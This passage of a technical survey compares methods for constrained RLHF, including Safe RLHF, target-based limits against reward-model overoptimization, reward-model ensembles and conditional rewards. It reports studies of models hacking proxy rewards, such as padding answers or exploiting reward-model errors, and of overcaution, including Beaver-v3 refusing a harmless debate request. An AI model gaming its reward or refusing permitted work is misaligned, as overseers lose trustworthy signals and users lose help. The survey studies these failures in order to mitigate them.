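Dai and colleagues trained a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model, in three rounds, each with new human labels, a new reward model and a new cost model. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% for the final model, Beaver-v3. In human comparisons, Beaver-v3's Elo rating was 363.86 points higher than the original's for helpfulness and 237.98 points higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, these gaps correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons.

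These gains are large, but they measure the combined effect of the whole procedure. Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the current model and expanded the training set with prompts that had produced harmful responses. This red-teaming would probably have made a model with a fixed harm weight safer too. The threshold, the multiplier's step size and the weight on a supervised training loss also changed between rounds. Without a three-round run at a fixed harm weight, we can't tell how much of the fall from 53% to 2% came from the multiplier.

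Dai and colleagues also did not report how often their models refused. The gain in helpfulness suggests that Beaver-v3 does not refuse everything, but the evaluation focuses on safety, and a polite refusal with an explanation can look helpful when the request is harmful. One of their examples suggests that Beaver-v3 may refuse too much. When a prompt asked for the advantages of restricting access to education, Beaver-v2 listed some and Beaver-v3 refused. They present the refusal as an improvement, but a student preparing for a debate might need that list.

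The threshold of −3 may have contributed to this. An answer with a cost of −2 is on the safe side of zero, but it still raises the average above −3. While the average exceeds the threshold, the multiplier keeps rising and refusals keep scoring better relative to useful answers. A constraint removes the incentive to refuse only if the developer sets a limit that useful answers can meet.

The most direct test of the adaptive multiplier compares it with seven fixed weights on cost: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 compared each resulting model's responses with those of the original Alpaca-7B. The two lowest weights improved helpfulness but reduced harmlessness, and the three highest did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but Safe RLHF outperformed both.

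GPT-4 may be a poor judge of the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) used a related model, GPT-4o-mini, to rate responses from many methods. Its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for scores from separate reward and cost models. A judge that treats safer answers as more helpful will tend to miss the helpfulness lost to excessive caution.

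The fixed-weight runs may also have had a weaker KL penalty. Their published reward is $r - \nu c$, with no division by $1+\nu$. If they kept the KL coefficient of 0.1, then at a weight of 10 the penalty was 5.5 times weaker relative to reward and cost than it would be in Safe RLHF with a multiplier of 10. Some of the damage at high weights could have come from the policy moving too far from its starting point. The experiment is reasonable evidence that a badly chosen fixed weight does harm, but weaker evidence that a carefully tuned one would do worse than Safe RLHF.

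### Images, and a broader test of fixed weights

*Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to models that take images as well as text. It kept separate labels for helpfulness and safety but graded safety on a seven-point scale from −3 to 3. A bare refusal scores 0 or 1, while a refusal that also gives a warning or useful advice scores 2 or 3, which encourages the policy to do more than decline.

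The cost model needed more data than the reward model. With 5,000 training examples, the reward model ranked pairs correctly 82.2% of the time and the cost model 54.5%, barely better than chance. With 30,000 examples, the figures were 86.3% and 80.4%. Ji and colleagues also had to cap the multiplier, because uncapped updates could make the model collapse.

GPT-4o compared each trained model with the same model before training, so a win rate of 0.5 means no change. LLaVA-1.6-7B's win rate averaged about 0.67 for both safety and helpfulness across five test sets. The reported gains of 34.2% in safety and 34.3% in helpfulness appear to be relative to 0.5, so each is about 17 percentage points.

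Training only for safety can produce a safer model than training for helpfulness under a safety constraint. On Ji and colleagues' own test set, LLaVA-1.5-7B reached a safety win rate of 0.957 when PPO maximized safety, compared with 0.579 under Safe RLHF-V, where its helpfulness win rate was 0.770. If the goal is the safest possible model, the lower safety score is a failure. If the goal is a helpful model that is safe enough, the lower score matters only if the model falls short of the required level of safety, which can't be determined from a win rate against another model.

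Ji and colleagues also varied the multiplier's starting value on Qwen2-VL-7B. When they kept the multiplier fixed, the results depended heavily on the value chosen, and in extreme cases the model produced gibberish. Both win rates stayed near 0.7 for all the starting values when the multiplier could adapt. This is good evidence that an adaptive multiplier saves tuning, though the best fixed value may have worked about as well.

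### Cheaper ways to enforce the limit

Safe RLHF is expensive, because it requires a reward model, a cost model and reinforcement learning with the policy. Direct preference optimization (DPO) avoids much of this by training the policy on ranked pairs without a separate reward model. It relies on a formula for the best policy under a reward $r$ and a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp(r(x,y)/\beta).$$

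Rearranging it gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a constant for each prompt, so the policy's probabilities can replace a reward model in the ranking loss.

Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, adapt this to a limit on harm. They first train a policy $\pi_R$ on the helpfulness rankings. The best policy $\pi$ for the combined reward $r - \lambda c$ then satisfies $c = (\beta/\lambda)\log(\pi_R/\pi)$, again up to a constant for each prompt. Substituting this into the ranking loss for harm gives

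$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\lambda}\left[\log\frac{\pi_R(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_R(y_l \mid x)}{\pi(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)\right].$$

Minimizing this loss lowers the probability of the more harmful response $y_w$ relative to $\pi_R$, and a larger multiplier lowers it further. The main version runs on one 96 GB processor, whereas Beaver-v3 needed eight 80 GB processors.

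Du and colleagues prove that, with enough data and enough updates, the amount by which the adaptive version's average cost exceeds its limit shrinks toward zero. But most of their experiments hold the multiplier at 1, 2, 3 or 4. The adaptive version starts from the model trained with a multiplier of 2 and runs for only 20 more steps. Du and colleagues report that these steps improved the model considerably, but their tables are hard to reconcile with this. At the threshold they chose, the adaptive model scores −3.0 for harmlessness and −10.0 for helpfulness. On the same test set and with the same scoring models, the model with a fixed multiplier of 3 scores 10.6 for harmlessness and 0.1 for helpfulness. The experiments therefore mostly support a well-chosen fixed multiplier, although the proof supports adaptive ones.

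Dhillon and colleagues enforce the limit without learning a multiplier at all. They train LLaMA-7B to imitate example answers, and require both average helpfulness and average harmlessness to reach set levels. A logarithmic barrier adds a penalty that grows as the policy approaches a limit from the safe side. With $k$ constraints and $z$ for the amount by which the policy exceeds a limit (negative when it is within the limit), the barrier acts like a multiplier of

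$$\hat\lambda = \frac{\mu}{k \max(-z,\; \mu^2)}.$$

As the parameter $\mu$ shrinks during training, the barrier becomes steeper at the limit and comes to have almost no effect on a policy well within it. With two constraints and $\mu = 0.1$, the implied multiplier is 5 at the limit but only 0.05 when the policy has a margin of 1. At $\mu = 0.01$, these values become 50 and 0.005.

They compared this with learned multipliers at three pairs of limits, and both approaches met the limits. Learned multipliers went further inside the limits than necessary. The loss on example answers was 0.814 to 0.820 with the barrier and 0.822 to 0.825 with learned multipliers, but these differences are tiny compared with the reported standard deviation of 0.3. A better reason to consider the barrier is that it has no learning rate for multipliers. Dhillon and colleagues found learned multipliers extremely sensitive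 to that setting.

### Applying the limit after training

In July 2026, Chittepu and colleagues applied the Safe RLHF trade-off to a model with fixed parameters. The simplest version samples 20 responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest $r - \lambda c$. To choose the multiplier $\lambda$, they use 2,000 prompts with 20 sampled responses each and again apply the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, now with $r - \lambda c$ as the reward. That policy's expected cost never rises as $\lambda$ increases, so a binary search can find the $\lambda$ at which the cost equals the limit. They tested a range of limits on Llama-3.2-3B, with the following results.

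| Limit on average cost | Multiplier | Average cost reached |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | no solution | |

The multiplier measures how much reward is lost per unit of added safety as the limit tightens. At a limit of −3 it is zero, because choosing the most helpful response already meets the limit. Tightening the limit from −4 to −4.5 raises the multiplier almost thirtyfold, and no multiplier achieves −5 with this base model. A developer can use such a table to see how much reward each limit would sacrifice before choosing one. With a single fixed weight, the developer would have no warning that a slightly stricter limit would sacrifice far more reward or be impossible to meet.

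### Comparisons with Safe RLHF on the same data

Researchers have tested two methods that need less compute directly against Safe RLHF, and neither has clearly outperformed it. Du and colleagues compared their models with Beaver-v3, which was trained with Safe RLHF, on that project's PKU-SafeRLHF test set. Beaver-v3 did better in evaluations by the project's reward and cost models and by GPT-4. The reward and cost models may favour Beaver-v3 because it was trained against similar ones. Du and colleagues' models scored higher on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

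Chittepu and colleagues retrained Safe RLHF on Llama-3.2-3B and tested it on 1,024 prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset of safety-related questions. Safe RLHF balanced helpfulness and harmlessness best of all the methods they compared, according to both the reward and cost models and GPT-4o-mini. Using the calibrated multiplier to choose among 20 responses came close to SafeDPO, a version of DPO that reorders training pairs using the safety labels. Without further training the language model, this method was about as harmless as SafeDPO and more helpful by the reward model's scores.

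Pandit and colleagues' rectified penalty is still the clearest improvement over Safe RLHF. It removes the adaptive multiplier but keeps a stated limit on harm.

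## The case for holding each reward model at a target

A limit on harm still lets the helpfulness score rise for as long as training runs, even though its reward model only approximates what people like. Some researchers think a learned reward is a good guide to quality only up to a certain level, so they want training to raise the score to that level and then stop raising it. This works only if true quality rises and then falls as the score increases, and if someone can find the turning point.

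### How a higher score comes to mean a worse response

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this turning point in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the large model's labels for 100,000 pairs of responses. The large model's score is the "gold" score and a small model's score is the proxy. When they trained a language model against a proxy, the proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell.

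They saw this both with PPO and with best-of-n sampling, which generates $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score follows

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the early gains, and $\beta$ describes how strongly the proxy's errors reduce them. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ for best-of-n, the gold score peaks at 1 when $d = 2$, which corresponds to choosing among about 150 responses. Choosing among 22,000 raises $d$ to 3 and lowers the gold score to 0.75.

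Larger reward models and more preference data reduced the damage. Policy size mattered little, and gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence for policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar improvement, but the two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score. That is a reason to define the stopping point by proxy score, although PPO reached a higher peak gold score.

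The gold score can keep rising indefinitely as an imperfect proxy is optimized. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the gold score, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of gold score on average. A fall requires some other kind of error, such as one that grows as responses become less like the reward model's training data. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists possible curves other than a rise and fall, including steady improvement and immediate decline. A target above the starting score makes sense only if quality initially improves as the proxy score rises.

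*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a GRPO run on legal reasoning in which accuracy seems to have declined from the start. At steps 15, 30 and 45 of 476, accuracy on 84 held-out examples was 0.50, 0.44 and 0.33, while the proxy reward rose. By the end of training, accuracy on a set of 320 examples had dropped by 0.43, and the answers were 86 words longer, with more citations and legal jargon. If accuracy was already falling before step 15, the best target for this reward would have been its starting value.

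Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO-type methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows overoptimization, but each round helps less than the one before.

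More preference data moves the turning point only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that, in a simplified model, the largest achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the allowed KL divergence. Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, the data limit the gain, and moving further from the starting model risks overoptimization. They tested the dependence on data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Under the formula, that 500-fold increase in data raises the useful KL divergence by only $\log 500$, or about 6.2.

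The square root of $\log M$ fitted the best gold scores far better than $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$, but barely better than $\log M$. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses, so the law still needs testing on policies that change during training. If it holds there, a developer who doubles the preference data shouldn't expect to push the reward much further.

### Finding the turning points

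*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) turned this pattern into a training method. It calls the score at which true quality starts to fall a proxy point. When a reward combines several scores, each can have its own proxy point, and stopping the whole run early may stop one score too late and another too soon, so the method gives each score a target.

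They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to write the next line in conversations from the DailyDialog dataset. One reward was METEOR, which measures how closely a reply matches the reference reply in words, synonyms and phrasing. The other reward compared the intent of the two replies. A classifier sorted each into a category such as "question" or "inform", and the model's reply scored 1 if the categories matched and 0 otherwise.

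The ground truth was the average of six other automatic metrics, three that compared the text with the reference reply and three that measured the diversity of the output. Moskovitz and colleagues chose these metrics so that overoptimization would occur with both rewards, and say they were not trying to model human preferences. The experiment therefore tests how to handle a turning point that exists, but gives no evidence about how often real reward models have one.

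To find the proxy points, the researchers trained models on one reward at a time, with no KL penalty, and plotted the evaluation score against the reward. Both curves rose and then fell. But training on intent also changes the METEOR score, so the peak on the intent curve partly reflects that change.

Suppose two scores start at 0, and training on either one raises the other half as fast. Suppose also that quality is highest when both scores equal 2, and falls with the squared distance from that point. A run that trains only on the first score reaches its best quality when the first score is 2.4 and the second is 1.2. Raising the first score past 2 does some harm, but it also raises the second, which is still too low. In a run that trains only on the second score, the two values are swapped. A developer who set each target from its own run would therefore choose 2.4 for both, which is too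 high.

Moskovitz and colleagues therefore pooled the data from the single-reward runs and fitted a degree-10 polynomial that predicts the evaluation score from both rewards, ignoring regions with little data. Its peak was not at the two separate proxy points, and targets taken from the peak worked better in later training. A polynomial this flexible can easily put a peak in the wrong place, so the later training result is more convincing evidence than the fitted peak.

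The main experiments used targets of 0.48 for intent and 0.23 for METEOR. An intent target of 0.48 means that slightly fewer than half the replies should match the reference intent. This is reasonable because a reply can be good without having the same intent as the one in the transcript.

### Four ways to use a target

Moskovitz and colleagues compared four ways of using these targets with ordinary PPO on a weighted sum.

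| Version | What training maximizes | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | Weighted sum of both scores | Limited KL divergence | Below the best two |
| Squared distance | Closeness of both scores to their targets, with fixed weights | None | Below the best two |
| At most | Weighted sum of both scores | Each score at or below its target | Unstable, below the best two |
| At least | Closeness to the starting model | Each score at or above its target | Second best |
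| Equality | Closeness to the starting model | Each score equal to its target | Slightly the best |

The best two versions minimize KL divergence and treat the reward models as constraints, whereas developers normally maximize reward and penalize or limit KL divergence. The best policy is then the one that reaches the reward targets with the least KL divergence from the starting model. Without the constraints, the best policy would be the unchanged starting model. If two policies both reach the targets of 0.48 and 0.23, and their KL divergences are 0.4 and 1.2, the first is better. An intent score above its target does not make a policy better.

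Under equality constraints, the policy trains on the reward

$$-\kappa + \xi_1 r_1 + \xi_2 r_2, \qquad \text{with} \qquad \xi_i \leftarrow \xi_i + \eta(\theta_i - \bar r_i),$$

where $\kappa$ is the KL term, $r_i$ is a score, $\bar r_i$ is its average, $\theta_i$ is its target and $\eta$ is a step size. (In practice Moskovitz and colleagues also squashed the multipliers into a range from −1 to 1.) Unlike the multiplier on a harm limit, $\xi_i$ can fall below zero if a score stays above its target. For intent, this means that matching the reference lowers the reward.

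The at-least version uses the same reward, but its multipliers cannot go below zero. The reward therefore stops pushing a score up once it passes its target, and the KL term usually pulls the score back. The score can still rise as a side effect of training on the other one. This happened with the intent score in the experiments, and may be why the equality version did slightly better.

In the at-most version, the objective pushes each score up while the constraint pushes it down. Moskovitz and colleagues attribute this version's weaker results to instability, and in one of their runs the multipliers and scores swing widely.

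The squared-distance version has a different problem. Its published reward subtracts $(r_i - \theta_i)^2$ for each score, but the intent score of a single reply is always 0 or 1, so no reply can hit the target of 0.48. If the code applied the formula to individual replies, it slightly favored getting the intent wrong, since the penalty is $0.52^2 = 0.27$ for a match and only $0.48^2 = 0.23$ for a mismatch. A constraint on the average avoids this because scores of 0 and 1 can average 0.48.

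### How well the targets worked

Moskovitz and colleagues chose the fixed weights from ten tuning runs, the same number they used to find the proxy points. The at-least and equality versions still reached higher average evaluation scores than the fixed-weight version across five random seeds.

Lowering both targets by 10% made the evaluation score rise faster at first but level off sooner. Raising both by 10% made the score end up lower, because training pushed the proxies past the point where they were useful. So the original targets were close to the best available, but an error of 10% was enough to hurt. A developer estimating proxy points from a few hundred human judgments could easily be off by that much.

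The equality version was also more stable than the fixed-weight version when Moskovitz and colleagues trained both for three times as long as planned. With fixed weights, the scores keep rising as long as training continues, so the weights suit a particular training length. Holding scores at a target makes the length less important.

Finding proxy points from ten preliminary runs takes a lot of compute, so they also searched for targets within a single run. They used Nelder–Mead, an optimization method that needs no gradients. With two scores, it starts with three pairs of targets. Equality training brings the policy to each pair in turn, and the evaluation metric scores the result. The method then replaces the worst pair with its reflection through the midpoint of the other two, going further in that direction if the new pair does well and pulling back if it does badly.

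This search performed strongly with 256,000 training steps, whereas ten preliminary runs and a final run of 128,000 steps each would take about 1.4 million. Moskovitz and colleagues had to start the search near the initial model's scores, because otherwise it produced target pairs that no policy could reach. They also allowed each pair at most an eighth of the run. One search settled on a local peak. They caution that the range of achievable targets was small, so a reasonable pair may have been among the first three.

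All of these methods need some access to true quality while searching for targets. This is easy with GPT-2 and six automatic metrics, but a developer who relied on human ratings would have to pause training and collect new ones for every candidate pair. A proxy point is also specific to one reward model. Retraining the reward model changes its errors and scale, so the developer would have to find the target again.

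Equality constraints have another weakness, which these experiments don't examine. A score can exceed its target because the policy has learned to exploit the reward model or because its responses have improved, and the multiplier responds the same way in both cases. A target found with one policy could therefore limit a later policy whose high score reflects better responses.

### Tests with learned reward models

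METEOR is a formula and the intent check is a simple classifier, but Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the equality version on reward models of the kind developers use for assistants, in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. They trained Alpaca-7B against proxy reward models with 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, and used an 8-billion-parameter model as the gold standard. They estimated the proxy point several times and used the most cautious value.

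Training kept the proxy score near the target, but the gold score kept changing and response lengths varied unpredictably. Many policies of unequal quality can have the same average proxy score. One may write clear answers of moderate length, while another gets the same score by padding its answers. Dai, Chen and colleagues conclude that the proxy score alone may not be enough to tell when overoptimization begins.

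This is a serious problem for the method, because the KL objective was supposed to select the best policy among those that reach the target. The multiplier may cause some of the problem, since Dai, Chen and colleagues also report the instability typical of Lagrangian training. They replaced the original squashing function with clipping because their runs had fewer updates. They also used only one reward model, so the experiment could not show the method's main advantage, which is holding several scores at different levels. With one score, a developer who can measure true quality could stop training when that quality peaks.

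Their own method does not use a target. It trains the reward model both to score responses and to predict the next token in its training data. During reinforcement learning, a token counts as unsupported if this model gives it a probability below 0.0001, and the algorithm assigns a very low value to any response that continues from that token. In one PPO run, the proxy agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of comparisons when the responses contained only supported tokens, and on 58.1% when they contained unsupported ones. The method kept unsupported tokens rare and reached the highest gold scores of the methods tested. If unfamiliar text is the main source of a reward model's errors, keeping the policy away from it addresses the cause more directly than capping the score.

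In *IR3*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) cap only the part of the reward that they believe is misleading. They start with a model that has learned to exploit its reward, and train a new reward model to distinguish that model's responses from those it gave before reinforcement learning. They then use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks internal activity into separate features, to split the reconstructed reward into a sum of contributions from those features. To divide the reward into a clean part and a "hacking" part, they find the features that contribute unusually much in a small set of examples where people have identified exploitation.

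They compared several ways of retraining the model with this information. One maximizes only the clean part. Another subtracts the hacking part with a fixed weight. A third maximizes the clean part while using an adaptive multiplier to limit the average hacking part, typically to 10–20% of its original level.

| Treatment | Gold score | Proxy score minus gold score | Refusals of harmless requests |
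|---|---|---|---|
| PPO on the original proxy | 3.52 | 1.86 | 23.4% |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 3.78 | 1.42 | 18.2% |
| Hacking part left out | 4.21 | 0.62 | 10.8% |
| Hacking part penalized at a fixed weight | 4.38 | 0.41 | 8.2% |
| Hacking part limited by a constraint | 4.35 | 0.45 | 8.8% |

The constraint did about as well as the fixed penalty, and leaving out the hacking part of the reward achieved most of the improvement. Knowing which part to distrust evidently mattered more than how training treated it. The method depends on having examples of the exploitation, usually 100 to 500, so it offers little protection against an exploit that nobody has noticed.

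Beigi and colleagues keep maximizing the clean part of the score, whereas Moskovitz and colleagues would stop raising the whole score once it reaches a target. Continuing to maximize is better if the split is accurate, because real improvements still earn reward. But if the clean part contains errors that the examples didn't reveal, further training can exploit them.

### Distrusting disagreement

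An ensemble of reward models offers a way to avoid choosing a target. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. The models tend to agree on familiar responses and disagree on those that one of them has misjudged. A conservative rule for combining their scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$ gives less reward when they disagree:

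$$R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{uncertain}} = \bar R - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{k}\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)^2.$$

Here $\bar R$ is the mean score and $\lambda$ is a fixed weight on the variance, unrelated to any constraint. Suppose all five models give one response a score of 2, while another response gets 1 from four of them and 8 from the fifth. The second response ranks higher under averaging, with a mean of 2.4. But its lowest score is 1, and its variance of 7.84 reduces its uncertainty-weighted score to about 1.6 when $\lambda = 0.1$. The first response scores 2 under both conservative rules, so it ranks higher under each.

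Coste and colleagues tested this on a policy with 1.4 billion parameters, and in some runs flipped 25% of the preference labels to imitate human disagreement. With best-of-n, neither conservative rule overoptimized, even when the labels were noisy, but plain averaging did. With PPO, the conservative rules reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 prevented it completely. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered its final gold score.

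An ensemble scores each response separately, so a response that all the models score highly can keep earning more reward, no matter how high the average reward already is. An ensemble needs no target, so nobody has to measure true quality to set one. It does require several reward models instead of one, although Coste and colleagues found little benefit from using more than four or five.

Ensembles fail when all their members make the same mistake. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that this happens even when the reward models differ in their pretraining, although such ensembles generalize better than those that differ only in fine-tuning. If every member overrates long answers, they will agree on the high scores and the policy will learn to write longer answers. In Dai, Chen and colleagues' experiments, responses under the uncertainty-weighted rule grew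 almost to the maximum length. Holding the score at a target could limit the damage from such a shared error, provided the developer had measured true quality when setting the target.

Dai, Chen and colleagues also ran a test with GPT-4o as the judge instead of a gold reward model. After 158 training steps, the win rates against the starting model were 46.8% for ordinary PPO, 51.8% for a worst-case ensemble, and 61.5% for their own method. They did not include constrained PPO in this test, so the evidence for holding several learned reward models at separate targets still comes mainly from experiments with GPT-2 and two automatic scores.

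## The case for writing thresholds into the reward itself

Moskovitz and colleagues needed a multiplier for each score because their targets applied to averages over many responses. A developer can avoid multipliers by building the threshold into the reward for each response. The algorithm then maximizes a single reward, as it does with fixed weighting.

There are three common ways to do this. With $r_1$ and $r_2$ for two scores, $r_{\text{ref}}$ for a reference level and $t$ for a threshold, they are

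$$R_{\text{saturating}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_{\text{ref}}), \qquad R_{\text{conditional}} = \begin{cases} r_1 & \text{if } r_2 \ge t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad R_{\text{product}} = r_1 r_2.$$

A saturating reward rises with the score and then levels off, so slightly improving a good response adds almost no reward. A conditional reward credits one quality, scored $r_1$, only if the same response reaches a threshold on another, scored $r_2$. A product reward, $r_1 r_2$, is zero if either score is zero, and it is identical to the conditional reward if $r_2$ can only be 0 or 1. *CARE* (2026), for example, multiplies its ordinary reward by a yes-or-no check for each known exploit.

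### Rewards that level off

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, call a response good if people would prefer it to a chosen reference response. A reward model trained on comparisons estimates the probability of this as $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$, and they train the policy on its logarithm:

$$u = \log \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}}).$$

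Suppose one response would beat the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%. With a KL coefficient of 1, training on the raw score makes the second response 10 times more likely relative to the first. Training on $u$ makes it only 1.01 times more likely. Most people would hardly notice the difference between the two responses, and the reward model probably can't measure it reliably.

The reference acts as the threshold. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used stock refusals such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they sampled 64 responses per prompt from the starting model and estimated the 85th percentile of their scores. This gives every prompt its own threshold without measuring true quality. But they chose the 85th percentile because it worked well as a default, so it may not be where quality stops improving.

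Adding transformed scores gives the logarithm of a product of probabilities. If one response has a 90% chance of beating each reference, and another has chances of 45% and 99%, their raw scores have the same sum. The products are 0.81 and 0.45, so the transformed reward favours the balanced response. When Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model to be both helpful and harmless, the transformed sum did better than the raw sum at every level of KL divergence they compared.

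*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$ without the logarithm. Both rewards flatten equally for good responses, but only the plain sigmoid also flattens for bad ones. For a response four points below the reference, gaining one point adds 0.97 to the logarithmic reward and only 0.03 to the plain sigmoid.

Gemma2-2B was trained with PPO, and another language model compared the trained model's responses with those of the model before reinforcement learning. The win rates below are adjusted for length.

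| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to one standard deviation around its running mean | 0.0% |
| Logarithm of the sigmoid | 47.6% |
| Score rescaled to between 0 and 1 | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% |

These results are stronger evidence for keeping rewards small than for making them level off. The rescaled reward never levels off, yet it came within four points of the sigmoid. The KL coefficient was only 0.005, so large raw scores could easily outweigh the penalty. In other runs, a stronger KL penalty or a fixed cap on the raw score also reduced reward hacking. Clipping may have failed because its ceiling rises with the running mean of the policy's scores.

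Fu and colleagues found that the sigmoid barely improved the best win rate reached during training. It mainly helped by keeping the policy near its best for longer, so it matters less exactly when training stops. The benefit was smaller with GRPO. They think this is because much of the benefit comes from stabilizing the value function in PPO, and GRPO doesn't have one.

### Four responses under three rewards

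In the next example, a policy writes four responses to a question about a hazardous chemical, and each response gets a correctness score and a safety score between 0 and 1. The example compares the sum of these scores, their product, and a conditional reward that equals the correctness score if safety is at least 0.7.

| Response | Correctness | Safety | Sum | Product | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
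| Complete but dangerous | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Nearly complete, slightly risky | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.48 | 0 |
| General outline | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.28 | 0.4 |
| Refusal | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

The average sum is 1.175, so under GRPO the dangerous response becomes slightly more likely and the outline less likely. The average product is 0.24, so the dangerous response becomes less likely and the outline more likely. Under the conditional reward, only the outline is above average. The other three get the same negative advantage, although the slightly risky response needed only a small change to pass.

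Doubling the weight on safety in the sum would put the dangerous response last, but it would also tie the refusal with the best response. A weight between 1.2 and 1.25 would rank the responses in the same order as the product does, but a developer would have to find that narrow range, and it would differ for another set of responses.

One weakness of a product is that it depends on where each scale has its zero. If correctness ran from 1 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, the refusal would move from last place to second. With a sum, adding a constant to one score has no effect under GRPO. The zero of a reward model trained on comparisons is arbitrary, so its scores need converting to a scale with a meaningful zero before being multiplied.

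*FACES* (2026) compares these approaches on replies to people seeking emotional support, with five candidates for each of 369 prompts. When candidates were ranked by a sum, 2.4% of the top quarter had a critical failure. None did when they were ranked by a gated reward or a geometric mean, which is a root of the product. This test only ranked existing replies, so it can't show what a policy would learn from each reward.

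### Paying for brevity only when the answer is right

Conditional rewards are most useful when one objective is much easier than another. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training a model to use tools, describes a reward that gave a point for a correct answer and extra points for good habits, such as grounding answers in evidence. The model could earn the extra points with a wrong answer, and they were often easier to get than the point for correctness.

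Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) had the same problem with length in *GDPO*. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on mathematics with one point for a correct answer and another for using at most 4,000 tokens. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed the share of overlong responses on AIME, a set of competition problems. They then gave the length point only to correct answers, so that a short correct answer scored 2, a long correct answer 1, and a wrong answer 0.

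This raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7% with their own variant of GRPO, which normalizes each reward separately, but it also raised the share of overlong responses from 0.2% to 12.3%. With ordinary GRPO, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3% and the share of overlong responses rose from 2.1% to 29.2%. Before training, the model's accuracy was 55.4%, and 85.6% of its responses were too long.

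The conditional reward improved accuracy by relaxing the length requirement on hard problems. That helps a developer who cares more about correct answers, but one who needs 99% of responses to fit within 4,000 tokens would prefer the original reward. The condition determines which objective takes priority, but not how often responses will be too long. It did make the weight on length easier to use, because lowering it from 1 to 0.25 now steadily increased the share of overlong responses.

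### Meta's mixture of judges

In *The Perfect Blend*, Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024) built a training method for Meta around conditional rewards. The method, constrained generative policy optimization (CGPO), aims to maximize a reward model's score while ensuring that every response meets every requirement and KL divergence stays within a limit. It uses no Lagrange multipliers.

The policy writes several responses to each prompt, and a set of judges checks them. Some judges are simple programs that compare a maths answer with the known solution, run code against tests, or check whether the response follows instructions such as "answer the question in two paragraphs". Others are language models that look for unsafe content, needless refusals, and claims that contradict verified facts. A response that fails any check counts as violating, however high its reward-model score, and the rest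 count as satisfying.

CGPO can use any of three optimizers, which treat the two groups differently. Calibrated-regularized policy gradient (CRPG) gives each response the reward

$$\max\left\{1 - \frac{\log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)}{K_{\max}},\; 0\right\} \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{all checks passed}] \cdot \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\bar y)\big),$$

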